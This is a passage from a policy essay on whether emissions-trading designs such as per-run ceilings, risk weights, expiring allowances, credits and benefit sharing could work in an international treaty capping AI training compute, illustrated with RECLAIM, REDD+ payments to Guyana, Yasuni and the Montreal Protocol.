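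A market can also move pollution without making local differences worse, as happened in Los Angeles. In 1994 the city's air-quality regulator replaced more than 40 rules with RECLAIM, a market covering 392 facilities that emitted nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide. Critics feared that factories in poor and minority neighbourhoods would buy permits and keep polluting. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) compared these facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California that still had to follow the ordinary rules. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell about 20 per cent further under RECLAIM, with no significant difference between neighbourhoods of different income or ethnicity. *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?* (Mansur and Sheriff) also concluded that every group had gained from RECLAIM's trading, though white and richer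 residents still had cleaner air.

California's later carbon market raised the same fear, because factories that emit carbon dioxide often also emit soot and nitrogen oxides. In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020) modelled where the pollution spread. They found that the market narrowed the gap in exposure between disadvantaged and other communities by 6 to 10 per cent a year between 2012 and 2017, at least for pollution from the industrial sites they studied.

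These results offer little reassurance about compute. The researchers explain, in an article published by UC Santa Barbara, that trading leaves more pollution at the factories where cuts cost the most. The pollution gap widens if disadvantaged people live downwind of those factories and narrows if other people do. In California, the expensive cuts happened not to be in the places where critics feared more pollution. The developer willing to pay the most for another unit of training compute is often the one with the largest run, so the highest bids would tend to come from the most dangerous runs.

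### A ceiling on each run

Governments could keep the market and add a limit on the size of each training run. *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (Tietenberg, 1995) describes a similar arrangement in American regulation of sulphur dioxide. A power station could buy allowances from anywhere in the country, but it still had to obey local air-quality rules, which blocked any purchase that would create a dangerous concentration nearby. Tietenberg expected the local rules to block few trades, if any, because the programme required such large cuts overall. A ceiling on training runs would restrict trading more often, because it would limit the largest buyer.

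The cost depends on how tight the ceiling is. The table assumes that F has no use for compute beyond what it can put into its largest run. Without trade, the cap costs 1,750.

| Ceiling on F's run | Total cost | Share of the saving from trade that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or more | 1,425 | 100% |
| 60 | 1,450 | 92% |
| 55 | 1,525 | 69% |
| 50 | 1,650 | 31% |

A ceiling of 60 loses very little of the benefit because the last few units F buys are worth only slightly more to F than to G. A ceiling of 50, which allows no increase, loses most of it. The actual loss would be smaller if F could make good use of several smaller runs.

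Without a ceiling, negotiators could keep F at 50 only by tightening the cap for everyone. The total would have to drop from 90 to 60, which would raise the cost to 2,700, far more than the cost of a cap of 90 with no trade. Tietenberg describes the same problem with air pollution. To get enough cuts from the factories that pollute a town, a single market also has to make distant factories cut emissions that barely affect it. In one simulation for nitrogen dioxide in Chicago, this made trading more than twice as expensive as ordinary regulation. In another, for soot and dust in the lower Delaware Valley, ordinary regulation cost eleven times as much as trading, so the comparison depends heavily on where the sources are.

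Inspectors would have to prevent developers from treating one long run as several short ones. If a developer trains a model with 50 units, stops, and later trains it with another 15, the model may be as capable as one trained in a single run of 65. The ceiling should therefore apply to all the training a model has received, including any done by another developer who then sold or shared the model. The ceiling would also have to come down as algorithms improve.

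### Risk weights

Christoph's multiplier, which makes a riskier developer hold more allowances for the same compute, is a trading ratio. Unlike a ceiling, it could account for differences in safeguards. But a fixed multiplier doesn't discourage large runs, because a developer with a multiplier of 1 needs as many allowances for its hundredth unit of compute as for its first.

The requirement could rise with size instead. Suppose a run of $C$ units needs

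$$\frac{C^2}{50}$$

allowances. A run of 50 units then needs 50 allowances and a run of 65 needs 84.5. Two runs of 25 need only 25 between them. This gives developers a reason to keep runs small, but it no longer fixes the total. With 50 allowances, a developer could do one run of 50 units or four runs of 25, which use 100.

Someone also has to set the weights, which is difficult even for air pollution, where researchers can draw on records of illness and death. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment on Muller and Mendelsohn's paper, noted that the damage estimates for nitrogen oxides were negative in many urban counties, meaning that an extra ton appeared to do good because of how the gas reacts with other pollutants. They warned that trading on such estimates could increase emissions. Muller and Mendelsohn published a reply on how to handle negative estimates and statistical uncertainty.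 An evaluator judging AI developers would have no record of past catastrophes to use.

Trade would also make a wrong multiplier more harmful. Suppose two developers have 30 allowances each and both have a multiplier of 1, but the first is really twice as dangerous per unit of compute as the second. Weighted by true danger, their allowances total 90. If the first developer buys 20 allowances from the second, that total rises to 110, although the recorded total stays at 60.

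Developers would also try to influence their weights. The AI Futures Project, which favours using outside assessors to limit each company's risk, expects companies to press the assessors for leniency. It also warns that a government could use assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a plain compute limit treats companies alike. Using assessments between states would be harder still, because each government would suspect the assessors of being lenient to its rivals.

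### Would a state sell to its rival?

Governments rarely mind which country emits a given tonne of carbon dioxide, but they do mind which country trains the most capable models, because these may help that country's army, spies and industry. A country that sells its compute quota at a profit can therefore still end up worse off.

In the three-state example, trade gives F another 15 units and leaves G 12.5 better off. If F and G are rivals, and each extra unit F holds harms G's security by more than 0.83, G would be better off with no trading. That threshold is small compared with the allowance price of 35, so even a slight worry about F is enough. G could refuse to sell its 5 units, but it can't stop H from selling 10. All three states together gain 325 from trade, so F and H could in principle compensate G for a harm of up to about 22 per unit. They would first have to agree on the size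 of a harm that nobody can measure and that G has a reason to exaggerate.

Montgomery mentions a related difficulty in his 1972 paper. The economist Kenneth Arrow had imagined a separate market for each kind of harm that one person causes another, but he was pessimistic about such markets because each would have only one buyer and one seller. If the United States had to buy China's consent to extra training, the two governments would likewise be bargaining without a market price to guide them.

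Arms control offers a precedent for quotas that states can transfer to allies but not to rivals. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe divided its members into two groups, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each group could have up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the treaty also limited armoured vehicles. The members of each group divided its total among themselves, and a state could change its share with 90 days' notice if the group stayed within its total (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). Belgium could give up part of its tank quota so that Germany could have more, but it could not transfer any to the Soviet Union. The treaty also set tighter limits in the far north and south of the area it covered, to make it harder for one side to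 encircle the other.

A compute treaty could copy the groups and let members pay one another for allowances. How much of the saving survives depends on who is in which group:

| States that may trade | F's use | Total cost | Share of the saving that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 65 | 1,425 | 100% |
| F and H | 60 | 1,450 | 92% |
| F and G | 60 | 1,650 | 31% |
| G and H | 50 | 1,650 | 31% |
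| None | 50 | 1,750 | 0% |

If F and G are the rivals and H is F's ally, nearly all of the saving remains, because H loses least by giving up compute. If H is G's ally, less than a third remains. Some evidence suggests that small markets can work. Tietenberg cites a study of American power companies in which trading among the chimneys of a single plant saved 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of new sulphur rules. Trading within a state saved another 20 per cent, and trading between states another 15 per cent. American AI developers could also trade with one another without moving any compute to a rival country.

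But fixed group totals would reassure G less than they reassured NATO and the Warsaw Pact. A tank is still one tank when it moves from one NATO army to another, but if H transfers ten units of compute to F, F can use them in a larger run than either state could have managed alone. G might therefore also insist on a ceiling for each run.

The European treaty also shows what happens when alliances change. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and many of its members later joined NATO, but the limits still applied to the original groups. States negotiated an adapted version, which NATO members refused to ratify until Russia kept a promise to withdraw troops from neighbouring countries. Russia stopped taking part in 2007, complaining, among other things, that neither version covered the Baltic states (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact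 Sheet*, 2022). In the compute example, if H changed sides and took its 10 units with it, F's group would fall from 60 units to 50 and G's would rise from 30 to 40, so F's group would have only a quarter more than G's instead of twice as much.

The balance of power can shift even if alliances stay the same. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal violations but cannot give states a reason to stay in an agreement as their relative power changes. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the American developers stopped. With a lead that short, an American government would be reluctant to sell China the quota for even a modest amount of training.

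### Saved allowances and idle chips

Banking does little harm in a carbon market. A company that saves 15 allowances and uses them two years later delays 15 tonnes of emissions, and the atmosphere ends up much the same. Banking compute, however, makes a larger run possible. Suppose F is entitled to 65 units a year after trade, but uses only 50 in each of the first two years. In the third year it can use 95. Its three-year total is still 195, but its largest run can be almost twice the size of the previous year's. F would probably have the chips to do this, because it used 100 units a year before the cap.

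The simplest remedy is to make allowances expire, as they did in Los Angeles, where firms could use a RECLAIM permit only during one twelve-month period. The regulator handed out too many permits at first, but the surplus disappeared each year instead of weakening later limits, as it could under Kyoto.

However, firms had no reserve when demand jumped. During California's electricity crisis, power stations ran much harder than usual and needed more permits. According to Fowlie and colleagues, the price of nitrogen oxide permits rose from about 2,000 dollars a ton in January 2000 to more than 120,000 in March 2001. The regulator took fourteen power producers out of the market and charged them 15,000 dollars for each ton above their allocation. By 2002 the price was below 2,000 dollars again.

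A compute regulator could not safely copy that fee, since a rich developer might pay it and train a larger model. It could instead let developers carry over a small part of their quota. If the limit were 5 per cent, F could save about 3 units and use at most 68 the next year. This would ease a shortage without allowing a sudden jump in compute use.

Expiring allowances would not stop developers from accumulating idle chips. If F's chips could perform 100 units of training when the treaty began, and F doubled its capacity each year for three years, it could then perform 800 units but would be allowed only 65. If the treaty then collapsed, F could train with twelve times as much compute as before. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and fears that it could cause a very fast takeoff, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Chips that were busy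 running existing models would pose much the same danger, because their owners could switch them to training. The project also warns that companies might use their chips during a pause to generate training data for later.

Plan A in *AI 2040* would let the United States and China each destroy the other's chips, so that neither could gain by leaving the agreement and racing ahead. A critic of *AI 2040* doubts that either government would accept this. A state whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain by triggering the destruction, and leaders would worry about an unstable rival doing so for unrelated reasons. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar to detect missile launches, but experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI takeoff had begun.

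A treaty could also limit the number of chips, as Plan A does through its cap on production. States would then have fewer chips to switch to training if the agreement failed, but also fewer for running their existing models.

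## Could states be paid for AI training they forgo?

Governments could pay a state not to train large AI models, but paying in tradable credits would probably defeat the cap on training. The credits would let their buyers train more, but nobody can check how much the state would otherwise have trained, and most states would have trained nothing large. Grants or access to AI models would avoid the worst of this problem because they don't entitle the payer to train more.

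### A credit for forgone training

The closest copy of the CDM would credit a state outside the cap in five steps:

1. The state forecasts how much compute it would use for training without the scheme. This is its baseline.
2. An auditor checks the forecast and a regulator approves it.
3. At the end of the year, inspectors measure how much the state really used.
4. The regulator issues one credit for each unit below the baseline.
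5. A capped state buys the credits and trains that much more.

Inspectors could manage the third step if the chips were in known data centres. The scheme fails at the second step. A dam's auditor can at least examine construction costs and the fuels that other power stations burn. For a training run that never happens, an auditor would have only the developer's plan, which is kept private and may change within months. A government can also announce a national AI programme while spending almost nothing, then collect credits for dropping it.

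Even honest forecasts of a state's compute use would vary widely. A state that uses one unit today would use 8 in three years if its compute doubled every year, and 64 if it quadrupled every year. Neither rate would be absurd for a state building its first large data centres.

The regulator could ask for proof, such as chips already bought or electricity contracts already signed. But states would then have a reason to buy chips just to be paid for leaving them idle. A baseline equal to past use would be much harder to inflate, but under it most states would have almost nothing to sell.

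The three-state example shows how much damage the credits could do. F, G and H share a cap of 90 units, and allowances cost 35 each. Suppose ten more states stay outside the cap. One of them would use 5 units for training, each worth 25 to it, and the other nine would do no large training runs. Each of the ten forecasts that it would use 5 units, and the regulator believes them all.

If all ten sold their credits, the capped states could use 140 units, and the price would fall to about 13. The one state with a real plan would then do better by training, so it drops out. The other nine sell 45 credits:

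| | No credits | With credits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used under the cap | 90 | 135 |
| Compute used outside the cap | 5 | 5 |
| World total | 95 | 140 |
| F's use | 65 | 85 |
| Price | 35 | 15 |

None of the 45 credits represents training that a state gave up. Without a cap, the world would have used 185 units, so the credits undo half of what the treaty achieved. Many CDM credits were also non-additional, but some CDM projects, such as burning methane at landfills, had little reason to exist without credits. AI training has no obvious equivalent.

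Some states outside the cap might have real training plans. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India and Singapore could host the supercomputers or data centres that train highly capable models. But if Singapore earned credits for turning a developer away, the developer could rent chips in another uncapped country. It would be safer to bring such states under the cap and let them sell part of a fixed quota. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), every state able to host frontier development would probably sign an agreement, leaving outsiders with much less capability. As more of those states joined, fewer outsiders would have real training plans to give up for credits.

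Nobody appears to have proposed credits for forgone training, so this section reasons from an invented example. The closest published criticism, in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), is that credit programmes in general have no cap, so a regulator could issue credits without limit.

### Norway's payments to Guyana

Governments have tried paying countries to forgo other activities. In 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to 250 million dollars over five years to keep its deforestation low. Guyana had cleared very little of its forest, which covers about 85 per cent of the country, so its position was much like that of a state that trains few AI models. Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018), in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, warn that such countries may forecast extremely high forest losses to secure large payments even if they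 do nothing.

The two governments first set a reference level, their term for the baseline, of 0.45 per cent of the forest lost a year. They based it on the studies then available in Guyana and on average rates in other countries, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm*. After a satellite study found that Guyana had lost 0.02 per cent a year between 1990 and 2009, the governments lowered the reference level, but only to 0.275 per cent. Kaieteur News (2011), a Guyanese newspaper, quoted an admission that this level alone would let Guyana earn significant payments while its deforestation rose.

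They therefore added a second test. Payments shrank if deforestation exceeded the 2010 rate of 0.056 per cent, and stopped at 0.1 per cent, as the Norwegian government explains. This gave Guyana a reason to stay below a fixed rate, however much forest it might otherwise have cleared. But 0.056 per cent was already almost three times the historical rate.

*Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) estimates the effect of the payments by comparing Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana" that received no money, built from data on other heavily forested countries, including Suriname and Gabon. From 2010 to 2015, the real Guyana lost 35 per cent less tree cover than the synthetic one. This reduction kept 12.8 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere. Gold mining causes most of Guyana's deforestation, and the price of gold had risen,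 so the researchers would have expected losses to grow without the payments.

The table shows how much the choice of baseline mattered in a year when Guyana lost 56 of every 100,000 hectares of forest. The third row applies the 35 per cent figure to deforestation. This comparison is rough because the researchers measured tree cover with different satellite data.

| Baseline | Expected loss (hectares) | Loss avoided (hectares) |
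|---|---|---|
| First reference level | 450 | 394 |
| Revised reference level | 275 | 219 |
| Implied by the synthetic Guyana | 86 | 30 |
| Historical rate | 20 | −36 |

By this calculation, the programme did some good, but the revised reference level exaggerated its effect about sevenfold. Norway received no Kyoto units in return, so the exaggeration did not allow it to emit more. If Norway had bought credits for 219 hectares and used them all, the result would have been a large net loss for the climate, despite the gain of 30 hectares.

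Even the measured effect is disputed. The economist Tim Laing told Mongabay (2019) that the synthetic Guyana may not capture what drove forest loss, partly because miners have learned to extract more gold from less land. He also said it was unclear how the programme could have reduced clearing, since little of the money had been spent in Guyana by then. Roopsind and his colleagues could not tell whether some of the clearing had moved to Suriname.

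They found that tree cover loss more than doubled after the payments ended in 2015. Guyana's forestry commission disagreed, using sharper satellite images to argue that deforestation had stayed low and that a severe El Niño had killed many of the trees. Experts would disagree far more about training runs that never took place than about lost trees. A synthetic control also requires similar countries with long records, and most countries have no record of large training runs.

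*The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022) is more critical, arguing that the high reference level all but guaranteed success on paper, which let Norway claim to have prevented more emissions and Guyana collect its money. In 2019 Norway paid out the rest of the 250 million dollars, although Guyana's deforestation rate had exceeded 0.056 per cent in several years. A frontier state that wanted its treaty to look successful might be just as lenient with the states it paid.

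### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil in the ground beneath Yasuni National Park, in the Amazon rainforest. In return he asked other countries for $3.6 billion, half of what the oil was then worth. Burning the oil would have released about 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price was roughly $9 a tonne.

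Correa abandoned the initiative in August 2013. By then donors had committed 52 million dollars and deposited 10 million in the fund, which the United Nations managed, according to CBD's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), a digest from the biodiversity treaty's secretariat. Correa put the total received at 13 million. Either way, Ecuador received less than 0.5 per cent of what it had asked for. Drilling began in 2016, and in 2023 Ecuadorians voted in a referendum to stop it, with no foreign payment on offer.

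Some donors doubted Correa's sincerity because he was expanding oil production elsewhere in the Amazon. Germany's development secretary, Gudrun Kopp, feared that paying would "set a precedent that could ultimately prove very costly", since other countries with oil could make the same demand. Germany eventually offered 47 million dollars for work in the park instead of contributing to the fund.

The same fear would be more serious for AI training, because any government can announce a training programme. Ecuador could at least prove that it had oil, and few countries could threaten to burn 846 million barrels.

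To reassure donors, Ecuador also gave anyone who contributed at least 50,000 dollars a certificate that it would have to repay if it ever drilled. The certificates earned no interest, so a government that broke its promise after ten years would have had a free ten-year loan. With AI, a refund also would not undo the harm, because the state that bought the credits might already have used them to train a larger model.

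### Paying the costs of compliance

The Montreal Protocol on ozone compensates developing countries without issuing them credits. Its members agree a timetable for phasing out harmful chemicals, and richer members pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of meeting the timetable. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs new equipment for 2 million dollars and a replacement chemical that costs 300,000 dollars more a year. If the Fund agrees to cover the equipment and two years of the higher running costs, it pays 2.6 million dollars.

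Officials still have to judge which equipment the factory would have bought anyway. But a mistake only wastes the Fund's money, because donors do not gain the right to produce more of the chemical. The Fund now also pays to destroy HFC-23, the gas whose destruction earned CDM factories far more than it cost. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* lists this work among projects in 22 countries that cost $14 million altogether.

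KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol. The Multilateral Fund was only partly responsible for this success, since manufacturers had affordable substitutes and the treaty restricted trade with states that did not join.

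Its members decide every three years how much to give. They provided a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. For the next three years, an expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments settled the new amount in Kigali in November 2026. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) gives it as $695 million, which could be a typo for $965 million. Either sum would be well below the estimate, so recipients bear the risk that donors pay less than compliance costs.

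A similar fund for AI could pay for chip registers, meters and inspectors, or compensate a state for a data centre it had to cancel. Officials could price all of these from invoices. But while a refrigerator factory that changes chemicals can still sell refrigerators, a state that gives up training large models has no substitute for them. It would lose mostly future income and military strength, which officials could not price from invoices. The fund would therefore suit states with small AI industries, whose main cost would be inspection, better than states with serious AI ambitions.

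Verification would be harder too, because hidden training leaves no trace comparable to the gases that emissions leave in the air. Scientists can check reported emissions against measurements of the atmosphere, which is how they noticed that reports of HFC-23 emissions did not match.

### Sharing AI with states that accept limits

Frontier states could instead share the benefits of AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things states could share: resources such as compute, access to finished models, and money from AI companies' profits or from taxes. It suggests making these benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its military use.

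Such a deal needs no baseline. Inspectors check only whether a state has stayed within the limit, and the state receives the same benefits whether or not it would have trained anything. In the ten-state example, nine states would still be paid even though they would not have trained anything, but the cap would stay at 90. Bargaining could bring back some of the baseline problem, because a government might announce a training programme to win a better offer.

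| What is shared | What happens if the recipient breaks the limit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The provider switches it off | The provider can also switch it off for other reasons |
| Compute | The provider can cut off rented chips but not recover exported ones | It can help the recipient train its own models |
| Money | Payments stop | A new government in the paying state can stop them too |

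Access to AI models is the easiest benefit to withdraw from a state that cheats, and for the same reason it creates the most dependence. If a country's hospital system or tax office runs on a foreign model, the provider has leverage over the whole country, which it could use in a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Dennis and colleagues note that a state which had planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdrew them. They also criticise deals that forbid recipients to develop competing models. But that restriction is the purpose of a deal to compensate states for forgone training, so some dependence is unavoidable.

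Access to AI models may also be worth little as payment. In January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states, though not in some war zones in Ukraine. A frontier state would have to offer more than customers could already buy, such as large discounts or models it otherwise withheld. Sharing withheld models could spread the capabilities the treaty was meant to contain.

Compute would help recipients build their own industry, which makes it attractive to them but risky for the treaty. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that sharing technology can intensify a race, because a state that was too far behind to compete may decide it now has a chance. A provider could rent out chips only for running models, but it would have to be able to tell whether they were being used for training. It might also require recipients to use its own companies' cloud services.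 The CDM is a warning here, since many of its technology transfers came with restrictive clauses that made the technology hard for recipients to adapt.

Paying states in money avoids these dangers, and an international fund could reduce dependence on one donor. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, compared nine global funds for health, climate and development. They recommend that no contributor hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, that donors commit money for three to five years at a time, and that the fund keep a year's spending in reserve. Their fund is meant to build up AI in poorer countries, not to compensate them for limits, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the design on AI. Under a compute treaty, the United States might have to provide most of the money while holding no more than a fifth of the votes, which Congress would probably dislike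 even more than buying allowances.

All these promises also have a timing problem. The recipient gives up training now, but most of the benefits arrive later, when the frontier state may be so far ahead that it can stop paying without fearing the consequences. Recipients could ask for money in advance, held by a neutral bank, or for shares in AI companies. Shares would be harder to cancel than yearly grants, but a state that accepted them as compensation for a limit would have a financial interest in how much those companies train, and so a reason to vote for loosening the limit.
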